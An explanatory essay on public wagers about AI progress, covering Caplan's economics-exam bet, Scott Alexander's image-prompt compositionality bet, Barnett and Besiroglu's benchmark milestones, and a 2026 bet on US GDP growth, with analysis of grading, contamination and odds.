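Caplan then graded a new set of GPT-4's answers, which a reader named Collin Gray had obtained for him. He reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he gave them 73, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

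Caplan first suspected contamination, the presence of a test's questions and answers in a model's training data. His January blog post included the exam and his suggested answers, so GPT-4 might have been repeating them. Friends who knew the field assured him that OpenAI had added no new training data. GPT-4's mistakes are also evidence against memorization, because on two of the six true-or-false questions it gave the opposite of the answer in Caplan's key.

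At the start of April, Caplan ran a better check. He had just written the first midterm for a new course, Econ 309, on economic problems and public policies, so GPT-4 could not have seen an earlier exam of his for the course. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, according to Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. An A started at 50. One question was how large a population must be before a pandemic measure does more harm than good, if it saves 800,000 life-years but lowers everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. GPT-4 correctly divided 800,000 by 0.01 and got 80 million.

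Because the exam was new, GPT-4 could not have memorized its answer key, but it could still have learned Caplan's opinions from his other writing. Two of the six questions were about his own views on why liberal Californians move to Texas and whether unpaid internships do more good than harm. Knowing his published views is hardly cheating, because his students were supposed to know them too, but part of the exam therefore tested knowledge of those views rather than economic reasoning.

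Contamination could cause a dispute over the bet, because the terms do not mention training data or internet access. If Caplan posts his midterms and keys online before the test, Barnett could choose an AI that has trained on them or can look them up. Only Barnett can appeal, so Caplan has no procedure for excluding a leaked exam. His best protection is to keep the next exams off the internet.

### How much the choice of exam mattered

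Two other professors gave GPT-4 their own exams, with much worse results.

| Exam | Grader | GPT-4's score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan's labor economics midterm | Barnett | 66/100 | A |
| The same midterm, new answers | Caplan | 73/100 | A |
| Caplan's Econ 309 midterm | Caplan | 74/90 | A |
| Aaronson's quantum computing final | Aaronson and his teaching assistant | 69/100 | B |
| Landsburg's economics questions | Landsburg | 4/90 | Fail |

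Aaronson tested GPT-4 on the 2019 final from his honors course at the University of Texas at Austin. As far as he knew, nobody had posted the exam online. He reports in *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!* that the students averaged 74.4, though many of the weaker ones had dropped the course before the final. GPT-4 got 17 of 20 true-or-false questions right and did well on concepts. It was weakest at calculation, where it often chose the right method but made mistakes carrying it out.

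The grading rules helped GPT-4 on Aaronson's exam. It correctly labeled one statement about a quantum game as true but cited an irrelevant theorem as the reason. Aaronson gave full credit because he graded only the true-or-false answer, as he would for his students. Caplan awards 2 points for the right answer and 8 for the explanation, so he would have given the same response 2 out of 10.

Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, tested an older ChatGPT and GPT-4 on nine questions from recent finals in his sophomore course. The older ChatGPT scored zero, and GPT-4 scored four points (Landsburg 2023, *GPT-4 Fails Economics*).

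One of Landsburg's questions describes 100 identical people who wait in line each day for raspberries at a controlled price. The government gives each of them a free coffee, which costs it $1 and which they value at 75 cents. GPT-4 subtracted the $75 of benefit from the $100 of cost and put the social cost at $25. But free coffee attracts more people to the line, which grows until the extra waiting cancels out the coffee's value. The social cost is therefore the full $100.

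In another question, a monopolist sells apples and competing growers sell pears at the same price. GPT-4 recommended the pear, on the grounds that competitive markets are efficient. Landsburg's answer is the apple, because a monopolist charges more than it costs to produce one more apple, while competition drives the price of a pear down to the cost of producing one more. At equal prices, the apple therefore costs society less to produce.

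Landsburg wrote questions on which the obvious textbook phrase leads to the wrong answer, and GPT-4 repeatedly relied on that phrase. Caplan would have had little reason to worry about losing in 2023 if he had bet on Landsburg's exam. His own questions can more often be answered well by briefly explaining a standard argument or an author's view. For example, one question on his labor economics midterm was about a remark by Landsburg on immigration, and GPT-4 got full marks for explaining it.

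Harder questions would probably not have protected Caplan for long. In 2026, Roberto Serrano of Brown University let students take the midterm in his advanced mathematical economics class at home. The average was 96, up from the 60s to the 80s in earlier years. When Serrano ran the exam through ChatGPT, it solved one problem in the same odd, convoluted way as many students had, and he concluded that cheating had been massive (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*).

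AI has improved similarly in physics since Aaronson's B. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, got 98% of the final answers right on 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Tabarrok, whom Caplan and Barnett named as their referee, describes this result in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026).

### A bettor who grades his own bet

Caplan has a conflict of interest. He writes the exams, decides what a good answer contains, awards the points and keeps Barnett's money if the total is too low. His questions leave him plenty of room for judgment. In one, a government starts licensing car mechanics without improving their work, and students must say whether it is true or false that mechanics' wages will "definitely" rise. Caplan's answer is "true", because licensing reduces the supply of mechanics. GPT-4 answered "false" and got 3 out of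 10. A reader of Barnett's post argued that "definitely" was too strong, since a license could be so easy to get that the supply hardly changes.

Caplan's political views affect the marks too. The Econ 309 exam included a question about whether a charity should fund an experiment with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. GPT-4 suggested that the experiment could provide useful evidence for policy. Caplan took off five of the 15 points, partly because GPT-4 missed what he considered the real purpose, to convince supporters that the idea is misguided. One commenter complained that this was "blatantly docking points for disagreeing with your politics." An AI that reasoned well from different assumptions could lose an A this way.

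His grade scale offsets some of this strictness. An A required only 60% of the points on the first exam and about 56% on the second, so GPT-4 could miss much of what was in his answer key and still do well.

Caplan also gave higher marks than Barnett, who stood to gain from a high score. For the two longer answers on the labor exam, Caplan awarded GPT-4 32 of the 40 points and Barnett awarded it 17. They were grading different answers, but the two answers to the minimum wage question made much the same argument, and Caplan awarded 17 out of 20 while Barnett awarded 8. That question required a diagram, which GPT-4 described in words, and Caplan took off no points for the missing drawing.

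The gap between 8 and 17 suggests that honest disagreement over partial credit could decide a close exam. Caplan could reduce bias by mixing the AI's answers in with his students' and grading them all without names. In 2023, GPT-4's answers would have been recognizable because they included a statement that it could not draw diagrams, but a newer model's answers could be harder to identify.

Tabarrok is a limited safeguard because he can exclude an exam but cannot raise a grade. A successful appeal therefore gives Barnett another try rather than an A. Tabarrok might sympathize with Caplan, his colleague, but he also started the dispute by praising AI's economics. Caplan's control over the questions may be harder to check than his grading. He could fill his next midterms with whatever AI still does badly, though his students would have to answer the same questions.

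Caplan's strongest reason to be fair is his reputation. He told the Guardian that he had won all 23 of his settled bets, and people will only keep betting with him if they trust him to settle honestly. Cheating Barnett would risk that reputation for $500. Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, about a bet on education statistics, calls him "way too honorable" to hide a loss. He also published GPT-4's answers beside his marks, so anyone can check his grading. Aaronson did the same, and lowered GPT-4's total from 73 to 69 after his readers found a wrong answer that had received full credit.

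These incentives persuaded at least one other bettor. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a later bet on the world economy in which he is again both bettor and judge. Unlike his agreement with Barnett, it requires the loser to pay and concede publicly within three months of a clear result.

### Why Caplan has not conceded

After the first A, Caplan admitted that base rates had failed him. After the second, he compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who believed only after touching the evidence. But he did not concede, and still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning "via luck." If the exam results were independent, this would imply he expected AI to get an A on about nine exams in ten.

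Others talked as if the bet were over. Aaronson wrote that only technicalities had kept Caplan from formally conceding. In the Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), the interviewer told Caplan that an AI had already got A's on five of his six exams, when it had got two. Caplan answered that it was reasonable to forecast that he would lose, and that he was hoping to get lucky.

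Two A's were strong evidence that Caplan had been wrong about AI, but they did not meet the resolution criteria. The bet's main condition was A's on five out of six exams, so calling the shortfall a technicality is unfair to him. The six exams also have to be his most recent when he runs the test, so they could include exams he had not yet written in 2023.

Caplan has won a bet on its exact wording before. He bet the writer Mark Steyn that Britain would not officially withdraw from the European Union before 2020. When Britain voted to leave in June 2016, readers on Econlib (2016) argued over whether he had already lost. Britain was still a member on January 1, 2020, and left 30 days later. Steyn agreed that Caplan was right, as Caplan recounts in *Steyn on Our EU Bet*.

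As of December 2026, Caplan does not appear to have run the six-exam test, formally conceded or paid Barnett. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions about his wagers, described him as undefeated about a year after GPT-4's two A's. Traders gave him a 7% chance of winning the exam bet, according to a listing, apparently from early 2025, beside the Manifold question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

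Even a 7% chance of Caplan winning now looks too high if the bet depends only on whether AI can do the work. GPT-4 earned two A's in 2023, and current models are far better at economics and at following a grader's instructions. Caplan's remaining chances depend mostly on unusual questions, a strict reading of his answer key, or a problem with the procedure.

Losing the bet would not commit Caplan to the view that AI will soon transform the economy. He told the Guardian that AI's economic effects would be larger and come sooner than he had thought, but that they could be ten times what he expected and still not be huge. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he acknowledged that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffed at the idea that it would wipe out humanity, the subject of his bet with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

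Barnett may have to wait for his money because the terms let Caplan run the test at any time until January 30, 2029. Caplan already holds Barnett's $500.

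## Scott Alexander's bet on images drawn from complex prompts

Scott Alexander's bet on AI pictures came out of an attempt to design stained glass windows. In June 2022 Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked DALL·E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He recalled in the post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that the results ranged from a library with a stained glass window to a creature that was half human and half raven.

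DALL·E 2 was bad at compositionality, which in a picture means giving each object the right properties and the right relations to other objects. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath, it drew most of the shapes and colors but mixed up what went where. A machine learning researcher who commented on a post by Marcus blamed the training, in which the model learned to match captions to images. A model can usually do this well by treating a caption as an unordered collection of words, because it rarely has to tell an astronaut riding a horse from a horse riding an astronaut.

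Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most of these problems, perhaps within months. Newer models had already overcome many of the flaws that critics saw as fundamental in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which he attributed mainly to scale. A commenter named Vitor disagreed, arguing that following such prompts required an internal model of the world, which these systems lacked, and that language models did well only when a request left plenty of room for interpretation, as with poetry. He called the problem "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would take human-level AI, and offered to bet.

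### The terms

Alexander first offered to bet $100 that an AI would draw the raven picture before 2025. Vitor asked for success on three of five prompts that combined concepts in different ways. They agreed on the final terms in the comments on Astral Codex Ten.

On June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image generator available, which Alexander would choose. It would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was "correct in every particular." Each prompt named a style and described a scene:

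1. Stained glass: a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

If the two bettors disagreed about the result, the writer Gwern would judge. If neither could get access to the best model, they would look at its developer's published examples, and nobody would pay unless they agreed on a winner.

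Under the original terms, the loser would pay $100, and Alexander asked Vitor for that amount when the bet ended. Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, reported in 2022 that Alexander stood to win $3,000, but gave no source for that figure.

### Victory after three months

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won. He had persuaded Google to run the prompts through Imagen and Parti, two models the public could not use. By his own scoring, Imagen succeeded on three prompts and Parti on two, while DALL·E 2 and the open model Stable Diffusion succeeded on none. Parti got a third prompt right on its eleventh picture, but only the first ten counted.

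Google did not allow Imagen to draw people, so Alexander replaced every person in the prompts with a robot. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that this made the cat prompt easier, because training images include many men in top hats but few robots in them. One reader tested the idea on DALL·E mini, a much weaker model, with a prompt that said explicitly that the cat wore the hat. Two of the nine pictures with a robot were correct, but none of the pictures with a man were, because the man wore the hat every time. The result fits the objection, though the sample is tiny.

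The robots also made the farmer prompt harder, since few pictures show robots farming. Alexander asked for some leniency and counted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He also counted the cat and llama images as successes, although readers could not see a bell on the llama's tail.

Edwin Chen of Surge AI showed the pictures to ten of the company's raters. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama picture, partly because the supposed bell looked like a globe on the animal's rear. The other three prompts failed. Surge AI also asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, so that knowing the prompt would not lead them to see details they expected. Nobody guessed that the bell was on the llama's tail or that the robot with the basketball was a farmer.

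Alexander accepted Chen's score of one out of five and withdrew his claim. Chen had no role under the terms of the bet, which set the test for June 1, 2025. Even a clear success in 2022 would therefore have shown only that Alexander was very likely to win. Alexander could have ended the bet early with Vitor's agreement, but had not asked for it. Vitor found out when he woke up to hundreds of comments treating the bet as over, and he did not concede.

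### From DALL·E 3 to GPT-4o

The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) still gave a 90% chance that a model would meet the terms in 2023 to Chen's satisfaction, but none did. In January 2024, Surge AI reported on ten pictures per prompt from each of two newer models, Midjourney and DALL·E 3, with five raters judging every picture. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. DALL·E 3 passed on the cat and farmer prompts, one short of a win.

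DALL·E 3 came closest to a third success with the fox prompt. In one picture, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut instead of being held. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but raters who had not seen the prompt described a tongue or a cherry at its mouth instead of lipstick.

In December 2024 Alexander scored pictures from Google's Imagen 3 at three out of five, enough to win if a judge agreed. The llama finally had a bell on its tail, but the raven picture wasn't stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. A reader who tried Imagen 3 separately reported that it got four out of five, missing only the stained glass. Both scores could be right, because a model draws different pictures each time. Alexander could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline.

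On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the model got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won."

| Prompt | Imagen, 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL·E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Gwern) |
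|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 pictures | Fail | Pass |
| Cat | Pass | Pass | 9 of 10 pictures | Pass | Pass |
| Llama | Pass | Raters split 5–5 | 0 of 10 pictures | Pass | Pass |
| Fox | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 pictures | Fail | Pass |
| Farmer | Pass | Fail | 2 of 10 pictures | Pass | Pass |
| **Prompts passed** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

Vitor conceded, but complained in the comments on Astral Codex Ten about how Alexander had treated him. Alexander had written that the two of them agreed to let robots stand in for people, but Vitor said he had never agreed to this. He also pointed out that Alexander had apologized to several well-known people for the false victory, but not to him. Alexander apologized in the blog's *Open Thread 390*, admitting that he had changed the terms slightly and had claimed and retracted victory without consulting Vitor.

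### Who wears the hat?

The cat prompt contains at least six requirements: an oil painting, a man, a factory, a cat, the man looking at the cat, and a top hat on the right head. The bet's terms required every detail to be correct but did not specify how obvious each one had to be. The one rater who rejected Imagen's best cat picture thought it didn't look like an oil painting or a factory. Surge AI passed the picture because most raters accepted it, but the bet had no majority rule, and a judge who insisted on every detail could have failed it.

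The grammar also allows either the man or the cat to wear the hat. Alexander's terms did not specify which, and a reader asked about this soon after he posted them. Surge AI's raters thought the cat was the more likely wearer. If a man in a hat had counted, the prompt would have been a weaker test of compositionality, because people in pictures usually wear the hats, so a model that ignores word order will tend to put the hat on the man.

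The basketball caused a similar problem, since most basketballs are orange and a model has to depart from most of its training images to draw a red one. The color was the main reason Surge AI's raters rejected eight of DALL·E 3's ten farmer pictures. The color of GPT-4o's ball was also debatable. Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, which makes red look more orange. One reader replied that a human artist would have made the ball obviously red.

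Alexander needed only three of the five prompts to win, so Gwern's ruling on the ball did not decide the bet. Other readers questioned the stained glass, the factory and the shape of the fox's face. One of the stricter readers thought four out of five would be a fairer score.

### What ten tries are worth

The rule that one good picture in ten was enough helped Alexander far more than any single ruling could. Suppose a model has a probability q of drawing a prompt correctly on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails all ten with probability (1 − q)¹⁰, so it passes the prompt with probability

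1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

A model that is right one time in five therefore has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing. DALL·E 3, for example, got two of its ten farmer pictures right.

The table shows what this does to the whole bet if the model is equally good at all five prompts.

| Chance that a picture is correct | Passes a prompt in ten tries | Wins the bet | Wins the bet with one try per prompt |
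|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

Alexander would almost certainly have won with a model that got one picture in five right, and he had an even chance with one that got only about one in 15 right. Vitor noticed the problem shortly after making the bet. He wrote in 2022 that taking the best sample made the AI's job too easy, but that he would not pull out over it.

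The bet's generous rule allowed ten tries per prompt, but DALL·E 3 still lost because it failed the raven, llama and fox prompts on all ten. GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try. A model that gets each prompt right one time in five would do that only once in 3,125 attempts, so GPT-4o was almost certainly much more reliable than the bet required.

### Does the result show understanding?

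Vitor admitted that he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot." He noted that he would have won if the bet had run for two years instead of three, and DALL·E 3's score in January 2024 supports this. He thought that the prompts had turned out a bit too easy and that AI was still far from truly solving the problem. As evidence, he described asking Anthropic's Claude to add a small feature to a script. Claude correctly described the changes it needed to make, but the script it returned was about half as long as the original and did not run. Vitor saw this as the same weakness, a failure to satisfy several instructions at once.

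In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander had invited this criticism by describing the bet in 2025 as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", when the terms required only three correct pictures. In 2022 he had been careful not to claim that Imagen had fully mastered compositionality.

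Marcus also suspected contamination, since the prompts had been public for three years and developers could have trained on them. Alexander replied that GPT-4o did well on other prompts of similar difficulty. Marcus's own tests support that reply. In one that wasn't part of the bet, GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. Training on the five prompts may have helped a little, but it can't explain success on new ones.

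The prompts that GPT-4o failed were better evidence for Marcus. He asked for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. Some of these mistakes may come from a tendency to draw things as they usually look, as with the orange basketball, but the prompt also has many more details than any of the five in the bet.

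Alexander had already reported a similar failure. He asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, and a raven on the fox's shoulder with a key in its mouth. In the image, the raven was almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, but acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect because the model has access to the prompt the whole time.

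Alexander does not think there is a sharp line between matching patterns and understanding. He thinks a system moves from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and people call it understanding when the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. Marcus thinks language models have inherent limitations that will keep causing failures, however many known examples developers fix.

The bet could not settle that disagreement, because its criteria concerned only the pictures. Either GPT-4o had a model of the world that was good enough for these scenes, or Vitor was wrong that the five prompts required one. In both cases, he was wrong that drawing such scenes would take human-level AI.

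A stronger test would use unpublished prompts, score every picture instead of the best of ten, and add details until the model started to fail. Marcus predicted in 2025 that clear failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, which is a year away.

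## Two bets settled by published numbers: benchmark scores and GDP growth

If a bet depends on a number that someone else publishes, nobody has to make a judgment call to settle it. In April 2022 Matthew Barnett, who later bet against Caplan, and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet that depended mostly on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions for comparing AI models. In August 2026 five people bet on the growth of US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces.

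### Seven milestones

The 2022 offer answered a post on the forum LessWrong. The post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%, and called on leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to raise the alarm. To show how strongly they disagreed, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these milestones would happen by a deadline:

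1. **MMLU.** A model, or several models together, scores over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects.
2. **Training.** A lab trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at the lowest prices of the three big cloud providers.
3. **MATH.** A model scores over 90% on MATH, a set of high school contest problems, without using a calculator or running code.
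4. **Programming.** A model solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark. Only its first program for each problem counts, and the program has to pass every test case.
5. **Olympiad.** A model clearly shows that it can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
6. **Dishes.** A robot washes dishes, takes them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet. It makes errors in under 1% of tests and takes less than 1.2 times as long as a person.
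7. **Driving.** Tesla reports that its full self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, including mistakes that a human driver stepped in to prevent.

Takers could choose even odds with a deadline of January 1, 2026, or 3-to-1 odds with a deadline of January 1, 2030. On the longer bet, Barnett and Besiroglu risked $1 to win $3, so they would break even with a 25% chance that at most one milestone would happen. Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version.

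One commenter pointed out that someone who saw a 30% chance of danger had no obvious reason to take a bet that needed a 50% or 75% chance of success. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of human-level AI, so anyone who thought such AI might be close should give them a much higher chance than 30%. This is a good answer for the benchmarks but a weaker one for the robot and the car, because the original post described a system that was extremely good at software engineering but not much better than existing AI at understanding the physical world.

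### Why any two of seven was a low bar

Barnett and Besiroglu could be right about five of the seven milestones and still lose. Suppose each milestone has the same probability p of happening by the deadline, and that they are independent. The chance that none happens is (1 − p)⁷, and the chance that exactly one happens is 7p(1 − p)⁶. The chance of two or more, which loses the bet, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶.

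At p = 20%, this is 1 − 0.21 − 0.37, or about 42%.

| Chance of each milestone | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 84% |

The even-odds bet was fair if each milestone had about a 23% chance of being reached by 2026, and the 3 to 1 bet was fair if each had about a 34% chance by 2030. Betting against the milestones could therefore be a bad bet even for someone who thought each one unlikely.

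In practice, the milestones are not independent, because the same improvements in AI make several of them more likely at once. That helps Barnett and Besiroglu when each milestone is unlikely. If all seven happened together or not at all, their chance of losing at p = 20% would be 20% instead of 42%. But the milestones also varied in difficulty, and two easy ones were enough to lose the bet. If two were independent and had a 75% chance each, Barnett and Besiroglu would lose 56% of the time even if the other five were impossible.

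Barnett understood the overall odds fairly well. When he announced the two takers, he wrote that he expected to lose the 2030 bet but thought the 3 to 1 odds made it worthwhile. After Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH in June 2022, he put his chances at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which are exactly the break-even points.

### What Barnett had missed

Barnett later reviewed each milestone and was shocked by how poor his reasoning had been on almost all of them. The table lists his assessment alongside what had happened by the end of 2025.

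| Milestone | Barnett's later view | Met by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | The trend pointed to 90% within a few years, and guessing already scores 25% | Doubtful |
| Training | Computing per run was doubling every six months, and 3.5 more years of that would lose it | Not established |
| MATH | About 80% of the problems only need a standard method | Yes |
| Programming | Incorrect programs could pass all the tests | Not established |
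| Olympiad | Gold might be easier than he had believed | Yes |
| Dishes | He still thought he was right | No |
| Driving | 100,000 miles is less than most people drive in a lifetime | No |

His most instructive mistake was about MATH. He believed its problems were difficult because other people, including the researchers who made the benchmark, said so. The best score at the time of the offer, 6.9%, seemed to confirm this. When he later downloaded the problems, he found that existing calculation software could solve some of them. He also noticed that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated language model, so it was weak evidence of what the larger models of 2022 could do.

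Professional forecasters made a similar error. *AI forecasting two years in* describes a set of commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. When the first results came in, the scores were at the far optimistic end of the range the forecasters had thought possible.

Some of Barnett's later criticisms of the bet were too harsh. He came to see the driving milestone as easy, but it stayed unmet longer than the math milestones, partly because its wording required Tesla to publish the figures. A commenter had asked to include other companies such as Waymo, but Barnett and Besiroglu left the condition unchanged.

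### Two early concessions

Barnett conceded his bet on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although no milestone had clearly been met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but OpenAI had not shown that it passed 80% on all 57 tasks. Barnett thought he would probably lose, and that even a win would be on a technicality. Caplan has not conceded his exam bet, although he expects to lose it.

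Barnett also had a practical reason. People had already begun announcing his defeat early, and he did not look forward to years of it. One reader thought a planned £900 million British supercomputer would meet the training milestone. Barnett replied that the $1 billion had to be the cost of a single training run, not of the machine. The detailed criteria support him, but the confusion is understandable because the summary of the milestone mentioned "hardware that would cost $1bn".

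Besiroglu conceded later, on December 23, 2023. One of the winners took the money early but offered to return it if AI progress turned out to be slower. Someone worried about dangerous AI would have welcomed losing the bet, because it would have meant slower progress.

The concessions were correct. Models passed 90% on MATH, and in July 2025 AI systems reached the gold medal score at the olympiad. With those two milestones, Barnett and Besiroglu lost both versions of the bet. But they lost the strict version less than six months before the 2026 deadline, so the bet was closer than the early concessions suggest. In early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave them an 8% chance. Barnett had written there that he could still win if something weird happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the benchmarks he had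 chosen. Something like this happened with APPS, as developers moved to newer coding tests.

### When the published number is wrong

The MMLU milestone may have been almost impossible to meet honestly. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. Of the virology questions checked, 57% contained errors, and about a third had a wrong official answer.

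A model that always chose the truly correct answer would therefore score only about 67% in virology, below the 80% it needed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best models in 2024, both scored 60% on the subject and 91% on its error-free questions. To reach 80% on the full set, a model would have to reproduce many of the mistakes, most likely by memorizing the answer key. That would not have counted, because the bet excluded models that had trained on test questions. Some people declared this milestone met because of GPT-4's high average, but the bet required 80% "on all tasks."

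A model can get different scores on the same benchmark, even one without errors. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) reports that Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU with an elaborate prompting method used by Google, but 83.7% with the standard one. When Mai and Liang retested other models with uniform prompts, GPT-4 dropped from 86.4% to 82.4% and Google's PaLM 2 from 81.2% to 78.6%. A bet with an 80% threshold for the average score could have been won or lost on PaLM 2's results, depending on whose test the bettors used. Barnett and Besiroglu partly addressed this problem by requiring results to follow the rules in the original benchmark papers.

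The training milestone could be met by using 10³⁰ operations or by spending $1 billion on compute, and the first was far harder to reach. A modern AI chip can do very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so even at full speed, 100,000 of them would need more than 300 years to do 10³⁰ operations. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the same chips would cost $1 billion in about 139 days. Only the spending route was realistic by 2026, and it is hard to check because labs seldom publish how many chips they used and for how long.

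Barnett and Besiroglu had no number to look up for the robot. In a dispute, they planned to email the first author of the paper, blog post or video, who would decide whether the robot qualified and would have had good reason to say yes.

### From benchmarks to the economy

Barnett, who lost the bet, said in 2023 that over the previous two years he had moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from around 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. He had argued from the start that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and that researchers usually respond to a solved benchmark by making a harder one.

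Economic growth is a more direct measure of how much AI changes the world than benchmark scores. The case for very fast growth is that an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise workers. If AI can do the work of people, investment produces workers too, and those workers can help produce more chips and better ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) concluded that AI able to replace human labor broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times faster. They examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled this out.

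Barnett bet on this possibility in 2023. Ted Sanders agreed to pay him if real gross world product, the world's total output adjusted for inflation, rose 30% above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. An equally large jump in world energy consumption would also count, which gives Barnett a second chance if the change doesn't show up in economic statistics. If Sanders loses, he owes Barnett the value by then of $4,000 invested in a stock index fund in July 2023. If Barnett loses, he owes Sanders the value of $1,000 invested the same way. Barnett then made a similar bet with Caplan for $2,000 against $500, without the energy condition.

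In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan argued that hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones, would hold AI back. He asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when builders wait a decade for permits. But the bet requires output to rise only 30% above its previous peak, so his argument about permits still applies, but with less force.

### The growth bet of August 2026

The economist Benjamin Moll proposed a larger bet on X on August 14, 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested terms the same day, and the parties had agreed by August 16. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per capita reaches at least 15% above its earlier peak by the end of 2033, and Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't.

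| Fast-growth side | Stake | Opponent | Opponent's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$60,000** | | **$240,000** |

The 4-to-1 odds imply a probability of 20%. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

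For each quarter, the test compares real GDP per capita with the highest figure for any quarter up to one year earlier. Suppose that the highest figure up to the second quarter of 2029 is $70,000. MacAskill's side wins if the figure for the second quarter of 2030 is at least

$70,000 × 1.15 = $80,500.

That would take growth of about 3.6% every quarter, while the US economy currently grows about 2% a year.

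Because GDP per capita is compared with its previous peak, a recovery from a recession can't win the bet. If GDP per capita fell from $70,000 to $60,000 in a slump and rebounded to $70,500 within a year, it would have grown 17.5% in that year but would be only 0.7% above the old peak, so it would not count. Moll posted this clause on August 15.

MacAskill posted a clause that only humans count in the population, which protects his side of the bet. If the government counted AI systems too, GDP per capita could fall sharply even as output grew rapidly. For example, adding 350 million AI systems to a population of 350 million people would halve GDP per capita for the same output.

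The figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes three estimates for each quarter and keeps revising them in later years. The bet ends as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter. However, if a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, small revisions could easily reverse the result, so the bettors wait for the third estimate. With a peak of $70,000, this range runs from $80,150 to $80,850. Revisions made after the bet ends cannot reopen it, so the loser cannot demand the money back years later.

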